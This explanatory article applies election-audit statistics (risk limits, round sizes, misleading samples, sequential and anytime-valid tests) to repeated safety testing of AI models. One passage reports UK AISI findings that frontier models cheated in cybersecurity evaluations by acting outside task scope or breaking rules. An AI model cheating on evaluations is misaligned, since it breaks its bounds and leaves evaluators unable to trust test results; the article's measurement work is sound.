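# Sample size per round and the risk of misleading results in repeated safety testing of AI models

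## What is an audit round, and how does repeated safety testing resemble one?

A safety test of an AI model is a kind of sampling. The tester gives the model a set of prompts or tasks, counts how often it does something unsafe, and infers from the count how it behaves on the far larger number of prompts that nobody tried. Developers keep changing models that the public already uses, so they repeat these tests. Each test takes money and staff time, so a tester with a fixed budget must choose between many small tests and a few large ones. With small tests in particular, an unsafe model can pass or an acceptable one can fail by chance alone.

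Election officials who audit a vote count know this danger well. They too examine a sample, usually in batches, and decide after each batch whether they have seen enough. Researchers have worked out how large a batch must be to rarely indicate the wrong winner, and much of that reasoning also applies to AI models. Some of it does not, because a deployed model may change, unlike ballots in a sealed box.

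### How officials audit an election

Computers count nearly all votes in the United States, and they sometimes miscount. A risk-limiting audit checks the count against the paper ballots. Officials read a random sample of ballots by hand and continue until the sample gives strong evidence that the reported winner won, or until they have counted every ballot. US election offices have tried out such audits since 2008, and Colorado completed the first statewide one in 2017, according to Verified Voting's *Risk-Limiting Audits*. The relevant type here is the ballot-polling audit, which Shein and Brown (2021), in *Risk-Limiting Audits*, compare to an exit poll that samples ballots instead of voters. The only information it needs from the voting machines is the name of the reported winner.

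The audit starts with officials drawing up a ballot manifest, which lists how many ballots each box or batch holds. *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* (Lindeman and Stark, 2012) gives the example of 822 ballots in three batches of 230, 312 and 280. Ballot 254 is then the 24th ballot in the second batch, and anyone with the manifest can find it, as long as nobody reorders the batch during the audit.

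Officials then draw the sample by generating random numbers between 1 and 822 and fetching the matching ballots. They can roll dice in public to get a starting number, or seed, and enter it into a published computer program that generates as many random-looking numbers as the audit needs. Any observer who knows the seed can rerun the program and check that the officials pulled the right ballots.

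An auditor then reads each ballot and updates a running measure of the evidence, which in Lindeman and Stark's version is called T and starts at 1. Suppose the reported winner got 60% of the valid votes. The auditor allows one percentage point of slack and works with 59%. Every ballot for the winner multiplies T by 2 × 0.59 = 1.18, and every valid ballot for anyone else multiplies it by 2 × 0.41 = 0.82. T is therefore the probability of drawing these ballots if the winner has 59% of the vote, divided by the probability of drawing them in a tie.

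When T rises above 9.9, the audit ends and the result stands. Fourteen ballots in a row for the winner would be enough, since 1.18 to the fourteenth power is 10.15, but that would take luck. Auditors should expect to read about 120 ballots if the winner's true share is 60%, about 480 if it is 55%, and about 3,860 if it is 52%.

If T falls below 0.011 instead, officials count every ballot by hand, and the hand count replaces the reported result. Officials may also order a full count at any earlier point. Huang, Rivest and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified Evaluation of Two-Candidate Ballot-Polling Election Auditing Methods*, suggest setting a maximum number of draws in advance and counting every ballot if the audit reaches that limit without confirming the winner.

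The two cut-offs come from a formula by the statistician Abraham Wald and depend on two chances of error. The first is the *risk limit*, the largest allowed chance that an audit confirms a wrong election outcome, here 10%. The second is the chance of an unnecessary full hand count when the winner really has at least 59% of the vote, here 1%. The formula gives cut-offs of 0.99/0.10 = 9.9 and 0.01/0.90 = 0.011. Lindeman and Stark warn against reading the risk limit as the chance that the final result is wrong, because it applies only when the reported outcome was wrong. The audit cannot replace a correct outcome with a wrong one, because only a full hand count can overturn a reported outcome.

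### Why officials work in rounds

Deciding after every single ballot keeps the expected number of ballots as low as possible, but officials much prefer to draw many at once. In a statewide audit the state has to tell each county which ballots to pull, and county staff have to find and unseal the boxes and report back. Officials therefore draw a *round*, a batch of items that they examine before anyone decides what to do next. (An *item* is one unit examined in a test: a ballot in an audit, one scored run of a model in a safety test.)

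In February 2022, Rhode Island's Board of Elections tried out a round-by-round audit method on a local question about school construction in the town of Portsmouth. *PROVIDENCE* (Broadrick, Vora and Zagórski, 2022), the paper that introduced the method, reports that the *margin*, the winner's share of the vote minus the loser's share, was about 0.26, or roughly 63% to 37%. The risk limit was 10%. The first round had 140 ballots, which gave a 95% *stopping probability*, the chance that a round gives enough evidence to end the audit when the reported result is right. By calculation from the paper's stopping rule, the board would have had to draw a second round if fewer than 79 of the 140 ballots were for the winning side. The audit stopped after the first round.

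The margin largely determines how much work an audit takes. For a contest with a margin of only 0.01 and the same risk limit, Broadrick and colleagues calculate that a first round of 17,272 ballots gives a stopping probability of 90%, rather than 95%. Officials could save labour with smaller rounds, but this would make it more likely that the loser leads in the sample.

### How testers repeat a safety test

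The repeated safety testing of ChatGPT's models is well documented. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a safety report that the company published with an August update, compares the new models' scores with those of earlier models in ChatGPT, including the May and June updates of a single model, GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page also lists a report on an October 2026 update to two later models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and a separate addendum for a Luna update on October 29.

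In one part of the August testing, OpenAI assembles difficult conversations, modelled on real use, in eight categories such as self-harm, extremism and gore. The model responds, a judge checks the response against OpenAI's policy, and the score is the share of responses that do not break the policy. The *failure rate*, which is 1 minus the score, is the share of runs, under stated prompts and settings, in which the model does what the test counts as unsafe. On the standard self-harm conversations, the failure rate was 15.6% for the original GPT-5.5 Instant, 12.5% after the May update, 6.3% after the June update and 6.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the August models.

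The failure rates depend on the prompts and settings used. OpenAI chose conversations that its existing models handled badly, so 6.6% is not an estimate of the failure rate among ordinary users. It also ran the models without the additional safeguards used in ChatGPT. The figures are useful for comparing releases on the same conversations.

A tester who wants a verdict as well as a comparison needs a *failure limit*, the highest failure rate they will accept. It corresponds to the 50% threshold in a two-candidate election. OpenAI mentions a "safety bar" in describing these tests but gives no number for it there, and it reports a comparison with the previous model.

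*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives general advice on setting up tests of this kind. The network links government bodies from nine countries and the European Union. It wrote the guide mainly for tests of what models *can* do, but safety testers make the same decisions about which items to include, how to word the prompts, how to run the model and how to score the output. For comparisons over time, the network recommends keeping the scoring criteria and the judge the same. The judge is often a language model, in which case testers should check its scores against human judgements on a representative sample.

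That last check has little equivalent in an election audit. Auditors agree on rules for reading a ballot and then treat the reading as the truth, but an automated judge can miss things. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, used one to look for cheating (actions that went outside a task's scope or broke its rules) in its cybersecurity tests. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes how the institute revised the judge several times to reduce false accusations and measured how many known cases it missed. AISI still treats the resulting rates as lower bounds.

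### How far chance can move a score

Even with a perfect judge, an observed failure rate would differ from the true one, because another draw of prompts and another set of runs would have produced a different count. Statisticians call this sampling error. Score each run 1 if the model fails and 0 if it does not. When the true failure rate is p, a single score has variance p(1 − p). The average of n independent scores has variance p(1 − p)/n, and the square root of that is the *standard error*, the typical distance between the observed rate and the true one:

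standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting the standard error beside every test score. The observed rate falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate about 95% of the time. The standard error formula assumes that the tester drew the items independently from a larger population, and the 95% rule becomes unreliable when a round contains only a handful of failures.

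| Items in the round | Standard error, true rate 10% | 95% range around 10% | Standard error, true rate 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.2 points | 1.7% to 18.3% | 7.1 points |
| 500 | 1.3 points | 7.4% to 12.6% | 2.2 points |
| 5,000 | 0.4 points | 9.2% to 10.8% | 0.7 points |

Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of n, a hundred times as many items gives only ten times the precision. Close elections need larger audit samples because the sample has to detect a small lead. With 500 ballots, the standard error is about 2.2 points whether the winner has 52% of the vote or 60%. That is more than the 2 points between 52% and a tie, but far less than the 10 points between 60% and a tie.

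Published results look less firm when the standard error is included. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the OpenAI model GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 runs, or 14.1%, in AISI's tests. If the runs were independent, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points and the 95% range is about 11% to 17%. The rates for two later OpenAI models, 11.4% and 12.6%, fall within that range, so these data provide little support for ranking the three.

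OpenAI reported that the failure rate on extremism rose from 5.7% for the June update to 9.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It found no statistically significant difference, meaning that chance could plausibly explain the rise. All the scores in that category are consistent with a set of 53 conversations. If the set was that small, the number of failures rose from three to five.

Language models normally pick their words partly at random, so the same model can answer a prompt safely on one run and unsafely on the next. According to the paper on *evalci* (2026), a software library for analysing test results, two tests of one model can differ by more than the published gap between two different models.

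### Two ways for a round to mislead

Sampling error does harm when it puts the observed failure rate on the opposite side of the failure limit from the true rate. A round gives *false reassurance* when it makes an unsafe model look acceptable. It gives a *false alarm* when it makes an acceptable model look unsafe or indicates a change that hasn't happened.

If a round has 50 items and a failure limit of 10%, a model passes with five failures or fewer. A model with a true failure rate of 12% should not pass, but it has a 44% chance of passing under the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible number of failures. A model with a true rate of 8% should pass, but it has a 21% chance of failing the round. With 500 items and the same 10% limit, these chances drop to about 9% and 5%.

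Huang and colleagues describe the same two errors for elections, which are certifying a wrong winner and recounting needlessly when the winner was right. A needless recount takes labour but still ends with the correct winner, because officials can count every ballot. A tester who suspects a false alarm, however, can run more prompts to make the estimate more precise but can never run every possible prompt.

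The underlying difference is that officials sample from a fixed set, which they protect by sealing the boxes and logging who handles them. A tester can run every item in a benchmark, which is a fixed collection of test questions, but that is not a full count of the questions that matter for safety. In its publication AI 800-3, NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the benchmark itself from its accuracy on the larger population of similar questions. Running every item addresses the first, though the answers still vary from run to run. Safety depends mostly on the second, and the model may also change between rounds.

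| Election audit | Repeated safety test |
|---|---|
| Ballot | One scored run of the model |
| Ballot manifest | List of prompts or tasks to draw from |
| Random draw of ballots | Random draw of prompts or tasks |
| Auditor reads the ballot | Judge scores the run, with some error |
| Winner's share, compared with 50% | Failure rate, compared with the failure limit |
| Margin | Gap between the failure rate and the failure limit |
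| Stop, or draw another round | Reach a verdict, or run more items |
| Confirming a wrong winner | False reassurance |
| Needless full hand count | False alarm |
| Fixed set of ballots | **No match:** possible prompts have no complete list, and the model can change |
| Full hand count as last resort | **No match:** more runs narrow the estimate but never complete a count |

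## How often does a small round point the wrong way?

During the Portsmouth audit in Rhode Island, staff recorded the order in which the 140 ballots were drawn so that researchers could study it later. Only 5 of the first 11 ballots favoured the school construction plan, although it had won easily. If the first round had been 11 ballots, officials would have had to report that the losing side was ahead.

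This was not especially bad luck, because with 62.8% of voters in favour, there is a 19% chance that 5 or fewer of 11 random ballots will favour the plan. In the full round of 140, the chance of seeing the losing side ahead drops to just under 1 in 1,000. The risk figures in the paper on PROVIDENCE, the method that Rhode Island was trying out, imply that 81 of the 140 ballots in the completed round favoured the plan. The Rhode Island Board of Elections' *Risk-limiting audit protocol for Rhode Island Minerva 2.0 pilot* (2022) lists 2,391 votes to approve the plan, 1,414 to reject it and 9 ballots with no vote. These totals give a margin of 977 out of 3,805 valid votes, or 0.257, although the PROVIDENCE paper also prints 0.2557 in one place.

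A round of 11 ballots would also have been very unlikely to end the audit. PROVIDENCE's stopping rule would have required all 11 to favour the plan, which had a 0.6% chance of happening. Broadrick and colleagues note that starting with so few would still have reduced the average number of ballots drawn over the whole audit.

The smallest possible round is a single ballot. If someone updates a running tally after every ballot in a long sample, the loser will be ahead at some point, purely by chance, with probability (1 − m)/(1 + m), where m is the margin. This standard result about random walks gives 59% for the Portsmouth vote and 90% for a margin of 0.05.

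Broadrick and colleagues define a *misleading sample* as a cumulative sample with more votes for a loser than for the true winner. A cumulative sample includes the ballots from all rounds so far, so it is not misleading if the loser leads among the new ballots of a second round but trails in the total. They propose that officials set a *misleading limit*, the largest chance of a misleading sample they will accept, and choose round sizes that stay within it.

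### How large the first round must be

We can derive the minimum number of ballots from a limit on how often a sample may mislead. Each ballot scores +1 if it is for the winner and −1 if it is for the loser, so the total score is the winner's lead in the sample. With a margin of m, the winner has a share of (1 + m)/2 and the loser (1 − m)/2, so the average score is m. Every squared score is 1, so the variance of a single score is 1 − m². After n independent ballots, the expected lead is nm and its standard deviation is √(n(1 − m²)).

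The sample misleads if the lead falls below zero. To do that, it must fall short of its expected value by more than nm. Measured in standard deviations, that distance is

nm / √(n(1 − m²)) = m√n / √(1 − m²)

In a large sample the lead follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Statistical tables give the number of standard deviations, z, that leaves a tail no larger than the misleading limit. It is 1.28 for a limit of 0.1, 2.33 for 0.01 and 3.09 for 0.001. Setting the distance equal to z and solving for n gives the minimum round:

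n ≈ z²(1 − m²) / m²

For a margin of 0.05 and a limit of 0.01, z² is 5.41 and (1 − m²)/m² is 399, so the formula gives 2,159 ballots. Broadrick and colleagues, who worked out minimum first rounds for five margins, give 2,163. Their other figures are just as close to the formula, whose results are in brackets here:

| Margin | Vote split | Misleading limit 0.1 | Misleading limit 0.01 | Misleading limit 0.001 |
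|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 62.5% to 37.5% | 25 (25) | 85 (81) | 149 (143) |
| 0.15 | 57.5% to 42.5% | 73 (71) | 239 (235) | 421 (415) |
| 0.05 | 52.5% to 47.5% | 657 (655) | 2,163 (2,159) | 3,815 (3,810) |
| 0.03 | 51.5% to 48.5% | 1,825 (1,823) | 6,011 (6,008) | 10,607 (10,601) |
| 0.01 | 50.5% to 49.5% | 16,423 (16,422) | 54,117 (54,114) | 95,491 (95,486) |

The formula underestimates the sample size by at most about six ballots, because the true distribution has a slightly longer tail towards the loser than the bell curve does. The paper's sample sizes are all odd, which rules out a tie in the sample.

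The margin affects the size of the round far more than the misleading limit does. Because n depends on 1/m², halving the margin roughly quadruples the number of ballots needed. With a limit of 0.01, the formula gives 536 ballots for a margin of 0.10 and 2,159 for 0.05. Cutting the margin from 0.05 to 0.01 multiplies the paper's figure by 25.

At a margin of 0.05, cutting the chance of a misleading sample from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 takes about 1,500 more ballots. Cutting it to 1 in 1,000 takes about 1,650 more, and by the formula, reaching 1 in 10,000 would take another 1,700 or so. Each tenfold cut takes a similar number of extra ballots because the tail of the bell curve shrinks so quickly. A planner who already has to draw thousands of ballots for a close contest can therefore make a misleading sample much less likely with less than twice as many ballots.

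The formula does not include the number of voters, so for a margin of 0.01 and a limit of 0.01, officials would need 54,117 ballots in a large state or a small one. That is about 1% of the 4.5 million ballots that Virginians cast in November 2024, but 14 times the number cast in Portsmouth. Officials would do better to count every ballot in a contest that small and that close.

Virginia's 2024 US Senate race had a margin of 8.98%, and staff in 125 localities pulled 1,878 ballots to audit it, according to the Virginia Department of Elections' *November 2024 Risk-Limiting Audit Report* (2025). If nearly all of those ballots had a vote for one of the two leading candidates, the formula gives a chance of roughly 1 in 20,000 that the loser would lead in the sample. A round of about 670 ballots would have kept that chance to 0.01. The audit met its 10% risk limit in the first round.

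Ballots with no vote, or with a vote for a minor candidate, are irrelevant to the comparison between the two leaders, so Broadrick and colleagues enlarge the round to make up for them. If one ballot in ten is irrelevant, a planner who needs 2,163 relevant ballots should draw about 2,400.

The paper's example of a 17,272-ballot first round with a 90% stopping probability does not fit this table. It gives the margin as 0.01, but the numbers fit a margin of 0.02. The audit would stop if at least 8,725 ballots were for the winner. A candidate with 51% of the vote (a margin of 0.02) would reach that number about 90% of the time, and a candidate with 50.5% (a margin of 0.01) only about 49%. For a margin of 0.01, a 90% stopping probability takes about 69,000 ballots.

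The limit on the chance of a misleading sample holds only if the margin used to choose the round size is no larger than the true margin. Officials know only the reported margin when they choose the size, and the machine count may have the right winner but overstate the lead. Suppose the reported margin is 0.05 and officials draw 2,163 ballots to keep the chance of a misleading sample to 1%. If the true margin is 0.03, the chance is about 8%, and if it is 0.01, the chance is about 32%.

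### How often a whole audit misleads

An audit that goes to a second or third round has more chances to show the loser ahead. The number of possible sequences of samples grows too fast for an easy calculation, so Broadrick and colleagues simulated audits by computer. They used a presidential contest in Virginia with a margin of 0.053 and a risk limit of 10%. (The paper's text dates the contest to 2016 and its captions to 2020. The margin fits 2016, since the gap in 2020 was about ten points.)

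For each stopping probability, the study ran 10,000 simulated audits, assuming that the reported result was right. The program made each round just large enough to give the audit that probability of stopping, given any ballots already drawn. The study then counted the audits that had a misleading sample after at least one round.

With the smallest rounds, as many as 20% of audits had a misleading round. To limit that share to 10%, officials would need rounds with a stopping probability of about 0.3. They would need a stopping probability of about 0.8 to limit it to 1%, and about 0.95 to limit it to 0.1%.

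The simulation gave similar results when repeated with the Portsmouth margin, which is about five times as large. This follows from the derivation above, because the chance of a misleading first round depends almost entirely on m√n, the expected lead in standard deviations, and so does the chance of stopping at a given risk limit. If officials in two contests aim for the same chance of stopping, the contest with the closer margin needs many more ballots, but the chance of a misleading sample is nearly the same in both.

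The paper's exact calculations for the first round support the simulations. Across the five margins in the table, the smallest first rounds that meet a limit of 0.01 have stopping probabilities between 0.79 and 0.82. For a limit of 0.001, the probability is about 0.96. These values are close to the simulated ones for the whole audit because audits with large rounds seldom reach a second round. For a limit of 0.1, the smallest first round has a stopping probability of only 0.20 to 0.25, compared with the roughly 0.3 required for the whole audit. Most audits with rounds that small continue past the first round, and the later rounds add some risk.

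The simulated figure for the strictest limit is the least precise. If the true chance is 0.001, only about 10 of 10,000 simulated audits will have a misleading sample, and that count could easily be 7 or 13 by luck. The simulation's agreement with the exact first-round figures is a better reason to trust this figure.

Officials who aim for a high stopping probability already get most of this protection. A first round with a 90% chance of ending the audit has only about a 0.4% chance of showing the loser ahead. The misleading limit starts to matter when officials try to save work with smaller rounds. In the paper's cost model, the cheapest schedule for the Virginia contest has a stopping probability of about 0.7, which is too low to meet a misleading limit of 0.01.

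### Why a misleading sample is not a wrong verdict

If the loser is ahead in the sample, the evidence is too weak to confirm the reported winner, so the audit continues. Drawing more ballots usually puts the winner ahead. At a margin of 0.05, the loser leads in about 10% of samples of 657 ballots, but in only about 1% of samples of 2,163.

A misleading first round can harm public trust. Broadrick and colleagues imagine a contest that the reported winner really won, though the loser's supporters insist that the result was false. Officials draw a small first round of ballots to save time, and by chance the loser leads. The loser's supporters celebrate. Officials then have to explain that they need a second round, after which they announce that the reported winner won after all. It can look as though they kept drawing ballots until they got the answer they wanted.

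That accusation would be fair if officials could stop as soon as the reported winner took the lead, since they could then confirm almost any close result by waiting for the sample to favour that candidate. The stopping rule requires much stronger evidence than a bare lead. But this is hard to explain to an angry crowd, and the authors argue that US election officials have good reason to think about their personal safety. They suggest that a limit of 0.01 or smaller on the chance of a misleading sample would be reasonable. This number is a judgement about how much doubt officials can risk causing. The authors' scenario is hypothetical, and they do not measure how much a misleading sample would damage trust.

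The Portsmouth ballots also show another way an audit can be hard to explain. BRAVO, an older ballot-polling method, can be applied to each ballot in the order drawn, so the audit may stop if the evidence was strong enough at any point in the round. On the Portsmouth sample, this version would have confirmed the result with a measured risk of 5.4%. If officials had instead applied BRAVO's test once to all 140 ballots, the measured risk would have been 36.6%, far above the 10% limit. Stopping would have been mathematically valid, but officials would have had to defend a decision that ignored the weaker evidence from later ballots. Broadrick and colleagues call this a misleading sequence. PROVIDENCE avoids it by using only the totals at the end of each round.

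A safety tester may be less protected from wrong decisions than an election official. A *misleading round* is one whose observed failure rate falls on the wrong side of the failure limit. If the tester approves or rejects the model after every round, a misleading round leads directly to a wrong decision. To get the same protection as the election official, the tester would also need the option to withhold the verdict and run more items.

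### The misleading limit and the risk limit

The two limits are easy to confuse. The misleading limit restricts the chance that the sample will suggest the reported winner did not win when they really did, while the risk limit restricts the chance that the audit will confirm a reported winner who did not win.

The stopping rule enforces an audit's risk limit, whatever the size of the rounds. A PROVIDENCE audit with a first round of 11 ballots is no more likely to exceed its risk limit than one with a first round of 140. But only larger rounds can reduce the chance of a misleading sample. An audit with a strict risk limit can therefore still embarrass officials with a misleading sample one time in five.

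When the reported loser leads in a sample, officials cannot tell at once whether the sample is misleading or the reported result is wrong. A larger round helps here too. With 11 Portsmouth ballots, the reported loser would lead 19% of the time if the official count was right and 50% of the time if the election was tied, since either candidate is equally likely to lead an odd-sized sample from a tie. A lead for the loser would therefore be weak evidence of a problem. With a round sized for a misleading limit of 0.01, the figures would be 1% and 50%, so the same lead would be a serious warning and a good reason to investigate the count while drawing more ballots.

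Plain-language explanations can blur these differences. Verified Voting's *Risk Limiting Audit RLA Messaging Guide for Election Officials* (2024) first describes the risk limit as "the maximum chance that the audit is wrong", then gives the precise meaning. A reader could take the first description to cover misleading samples as well.

The Rhode Island Board of Elections' press release on the Portsmouth audit, *R.I. Board of Elections Pilots New Algorithm To Make Risk Limiting Audits*, made a more serious mistake. It presents a measured risk of 4.18% as a 95.82% chance that the outcome was correct. The measured risk actually means that the sample would have ended the audit at any risk limit down to 4.18%. It isn't enough to calculate the chance that the outcome was correct, which also depends on how often voting machines report the wrong winner. The press release also gives the sample size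 as 240 ballots, while the protocol and the paper both give 140.

Suppose voting machines reported the wrong winner in 10 of 1,000 contests, and officials audited all of them with a 10% risk limit. On average, the audits would confirm at most 1 of the 10 wrong results and all 990 right ones, so up to about 0.1% of the confirmed results would be wrong. If the machines had been wrong in 100 contests, that figure would be up to 1.1% with the same risk limit. In a later report on the audit of a governor's race, the Rhode Island Board of Elections (2026) correctly included the condition when it wrote that, with a 9% risk limit, the audit had at least a 91% chance of uncovering the problem if the outcome was wrong.

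## How can results be checked after every round without raising the risk of error?

A tester who checks the results after every round and stops as soon as they look conclusive will be wrong more often than the test's stated error rate. Medical researchers face the same problem when they monitor a drug trial. Suppose that two treatments work equally well. A researcher who compares them with a test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false positive, a "significant" difference that is due to chance alone. That rate applies to a single test. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, gives the chance of at least one false positive when the researcher repeats the test at equal intervals as patients join the trial:

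| Number of looks | Chance of a false positive, testing at 5% each time | Level per look that keeps the overall chance at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 2.94% |
| 3 | 11% | 2.21% |
| 5 | 14% | 1.58% |
| 10 | 19% | 1.06% |
| 20 | 25% | 0.75% |

Five tests on five separate groups of patients would have a 23% chance of finding at least one false difference. Five looks at the same growing group have only a 14% chance, because each look includes the patients from earlier looks, so the results tend to agree. But the chance keeps rising with more looks, to 53% after 1,000, and a researcher who never stops looking is certain to find a false difference eventually.

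A safety tester could make the same mistake by comparing an updated model with its predecessor after every 100 conversations. If the update changed nothing, five such comparisons at the 5% significance level would give about a 14% chance of a false alarm.

### Planning the looks in advance

Pocock's remedy is to use a stricter significance level at every look, as in the last column of the table. He applied it to a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma, with five looks. At the last look, tumours had shrunk in 23 of 67 patients on one combination and 31 of 59 on the other. With a single test, this difference would have been significant, with a p-value of about 0.04 (the chance of a difference at least this large if the treatments were equally good). With five looks, the p-value had to be below 0.0158, so Pocock called the result "interesting but inconclusive".

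Statisticians call this a group sequential test. With five checks, the trial may need a sample up to about 21% larger than a single test would need for the same 90% chance of detecting a real difference, but it can stop early when the difference is large.

Other schedules are strictest at the start. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* warns that test statistics are unstable early in a trial. The O'Brien-Fleming design, which *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* compares with Pocock's, therefore requires much stronger evidence at the first look than at the last. With five looks and an overall significance level of 5%, the difference must reach 4.56 standard errors at the first look and 2.04 at the fifth, while Pocock's design requires 2.41 at every look.

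Both designs require choosing the number of looks in advance. Election officials would rather not do this, because they cannot know how many rounds an audit will take.

### BRAVO: a ratio that allows any number of looks

BRAVO, the older ballot-polling method, allows a look after every ballot. It uses the same kind of running measure as Lindeman and Stark's T, but without the lower cut-off. Let n be the number of ballots drawn so far, k the number for the reported winner, p the winner's reported share and α the risk limit. The audit stops when

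σ = p^k (1 − p)^(n − k) / (1/2)^n ≥ 1/α

Like T, σ is a likelihood ratio. It is the probability of the sample if the reported result is correct, divided by its probability if the true result is a tie. With a risk limit of 10%, σ must reach 10.

Extra checks do not add risk because σ does not grow on average in a tie. Each ballot for the reported winner multiplies σ by 2p, and each ballot for the loser multiplies it by 2(1 − p). In a tie the two are equally likely, so the average multiplier is ½ × 2p + ½ × 2(1 − p) = 1. σ starts at 1, and its expected value stays at 1 however many ballots officials draw. If they stop when σ reaches 10, they will do so in at most a tenth of tied elections, because σ is never negative and a larger share would push its average above 1. Huang and colleagues call such a quantity a nonnegative martingale. A tie is the worst case, so the risk is no higher if the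 reported winner actually lost.

BRAVO is less efficient when officials check the evidence only at the end of each round. *MINERVA* (Zagórski, McClearn and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with a reported share of 75%, a risk limit of 10% and rounds of 20 ballots. The evidence was strong enough to stop at ballot 22, but it had weakened by the end of that round and was still too weak after the third, so an audit that checked only at the end of each round would have continued to ballot 80.

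### MINERVA: counting the whole tail

MINERVA, the method that Zagórski and colleagues propose, is designed for rounds. It replaces the probability of exactly k winner ballots with the probability of k *or more*. For round j, the audit stops when

τ = Pr(at least k winner ballots, no earlier stop | result as reported) / Pr(at least k winner ballots, no earlier stop | tie) ≥ 1/α

Suppose a first round of 50 ballots has 32 for the winner, again with a reported share of 75%. The probability of exactly 32 is 2.64% if the report is right and 1.60% in a tie, so BRAVO's ratio is 1.65. The probability of at least 32 is about 97% if the report is right and 3.2% in a tie, a ratio of 29.9. MINERVA would stop with as few as 31 ballots for the winner, while BRAVO would need 34 at the end of the round.

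The lower threshold is safe because the two tails are the actual chances of stopping in that round if officials stop at k or more. The top line is the chance when the report is right, and the bottom line is the chance when the election is tied. The rule keeps the chance of stopping in a tie to at most α times the chance when the report is right. Added up over all the rounds, the total risk is at most α, because the total chance of stopping when the report is right cannot exceed 1.

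For the 2020 presidential contest in Michigan, Zagórski and colleagues calculate that a first round needs 8,807 ballots with MINERVA to have a 90% chance of ending the audit, compared with 18,161 with BRAVO applied at the end of the round. Applying BRAVO after each ballot, in the order drawn, would reduce its total to 12,293, but staff would have to record that order.

However, the proof assumes that officials fix the round sizes before the audit starts. The tail includes samples that officials could have drawn but did not. If officials choose the size of the second round after seeing the first, those samples might have led to a second round of a different size, and nobody had shown that the risk limit still held in that case.

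### PROVIDENCE: choosing the next round after seeing the last

PROVIDENCE removes this restriction by treating past and new ballots differently. It uses BRAVO's ratio for the ballots already drawn and MINERVA's first-round ratio for the new ones, and stops when

ω = σ(all earlier rounds) × τ(new round alone) ≥ 1/α

In the first round there are no earlier ballots, so σ is 1 and the rule is the same as MINERVA's.

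In the two-round example from Broadrick and colleagues, the first round samples 17,272 ballots. A margin of 0.02 (51% to 49%) fits the example's numbers. At that margin, the reported winner has a 90.0% chance of reaching the threshold of 8,725 ballots if the reported result is right, compared with 8.9% if the election was a tie. The ratio of these probabilities is 10.1, just above the 10 that a 10% risk limit requires.

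Suppose the winner gets 8,724 ballots. The tail ratio is 9.9, just below the required 10. Officials cannot carry that ratio into the second round because they now know the exact count, which is only 1.068 times as likely under the reported result as in a tie. This likelihood ratio is what carries over, so the new ballots must supply a tail ratio of at least 10/1.068, or about 9.4.

Officials can achieve this with a 90% stopping probability by drawing 16,806 more ballots and stopping if at least 8,488 are for the winner. The chance of that many is 90.1% if the report is right and 9.6% in a tie. If the first round had been less favourable, they could have drawn a larger second one:

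| Winner ballots in the first round | Likelihood ratio carried forward | Total ballots after round two, PROVIDENCE | Total ballots after round two, MINERVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,724 | 1.07 | 34,078 (90% chance of stopping) | 43,180 (95%) |
| 8,637 | 0.03 | 58,007 (90%) | 43,180 (73%) |

The MINERVA column uses the default schedule in Arlo, a widely used audit program, which makes each new round 1.5 times as large as the one before. PROVIDENCE uses about 9,100 fewer ballots after the near miss and avoids an undersized second round after the poor start. Broadrick and colleagues report that Arlo now offers PROVIDENCE as an option.

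The proof that flexible rounds keep the risk limit goes through one sequence of round results at a time. In one such sequence, the first round gives exactly 8,724 ballots for the reported winner and the second ends the audit. If the reported result is right, these steps have probabilities of 0.264% and 90.1%, which multiply to 0.238%. In a tie, the probabilities are 0.248% and 9.6%, which multiply to 0.024%. The sequence is ten times less likely in a tie because the rule requires ω, the ratio of these two products, to be at least 10.

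In general, for any earlier count c, the rule guarantees that

Pr(count c, then stop | tie) ≤ α × Pr(count c, then stop | result as reported)

This holds for each c separately, so officials can choose a different next round for every c. Adding the inequalities over all possible counts and rounds shows that the total risk is at most α times the total chance of stopping. That chance can't exceed 1, so the total risk is at most α, even if someone chooses the round sizes to get a wrong result confirmed. Broadrick and colleagues simulated 10,000 audits of a tied election at each of many reported margins, and fewer than 10% confirmed the reported winner.

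### Betting against a claim

BRAVO is an early example of an *anytime-valid test*, a test whose error guarantee holds however often the tester checks the results and whenever testing stops. Modern versions use an *e-process*, which Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, explain in terms of betting. The tester starts with $1 and bets against the null hypothesis, the claim under test. The tester can use all past results to choose the next bet, but the bet must not be profitable on average if the claim is true. The expected wealth W then satisfies

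E(W when testing stops) ≤ 1, for every stopping rule, if the null hypothesis is true

By the same argument as for BRAVO, the chance that W ever reaches 1/α is at most α. A tester who accepts a 5% chance of error can reject the claim once the $1 has become $20.

PROVIDENCE also fits this description, as a short calculation from its formula shows. BRAVO's bet pays more for every extra winner ballot, so a very good round yields far more than the $10 needed. PROVIDENCE in effect pays the same for every count at or above the threshold and uses the surplus from the highest counts to lower the threshold, while keeping the bet fair in a tie.

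Suppose a safety test has a failure limit of 10%, and the tester tries to reject the claim that the model's failure rate is at least 10% by betting that it is 5%. Each safe run multiplies the tester's wealth by 0.95/0.90, or 1.056, and each failure multiplies it by 0.05/0.10, or 0.5. At a true failure rate of 10%, the average multiplier is 0.9 × 1.056 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 1, and at higher rates it is below 1. The model passes when the wealth reaches $20. Fifty-six safe runs in a row would be enough, and each failure adds about 13 to the number of safe runs needed. If the true rate is 5%, the test should take about 180 runs on average.

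The tester can also run a second bet, which grows when the model fails, and reject the model if that bet reaches $20. Until one of the two bets reaches $20, the tester gives no verdict and runs more items.

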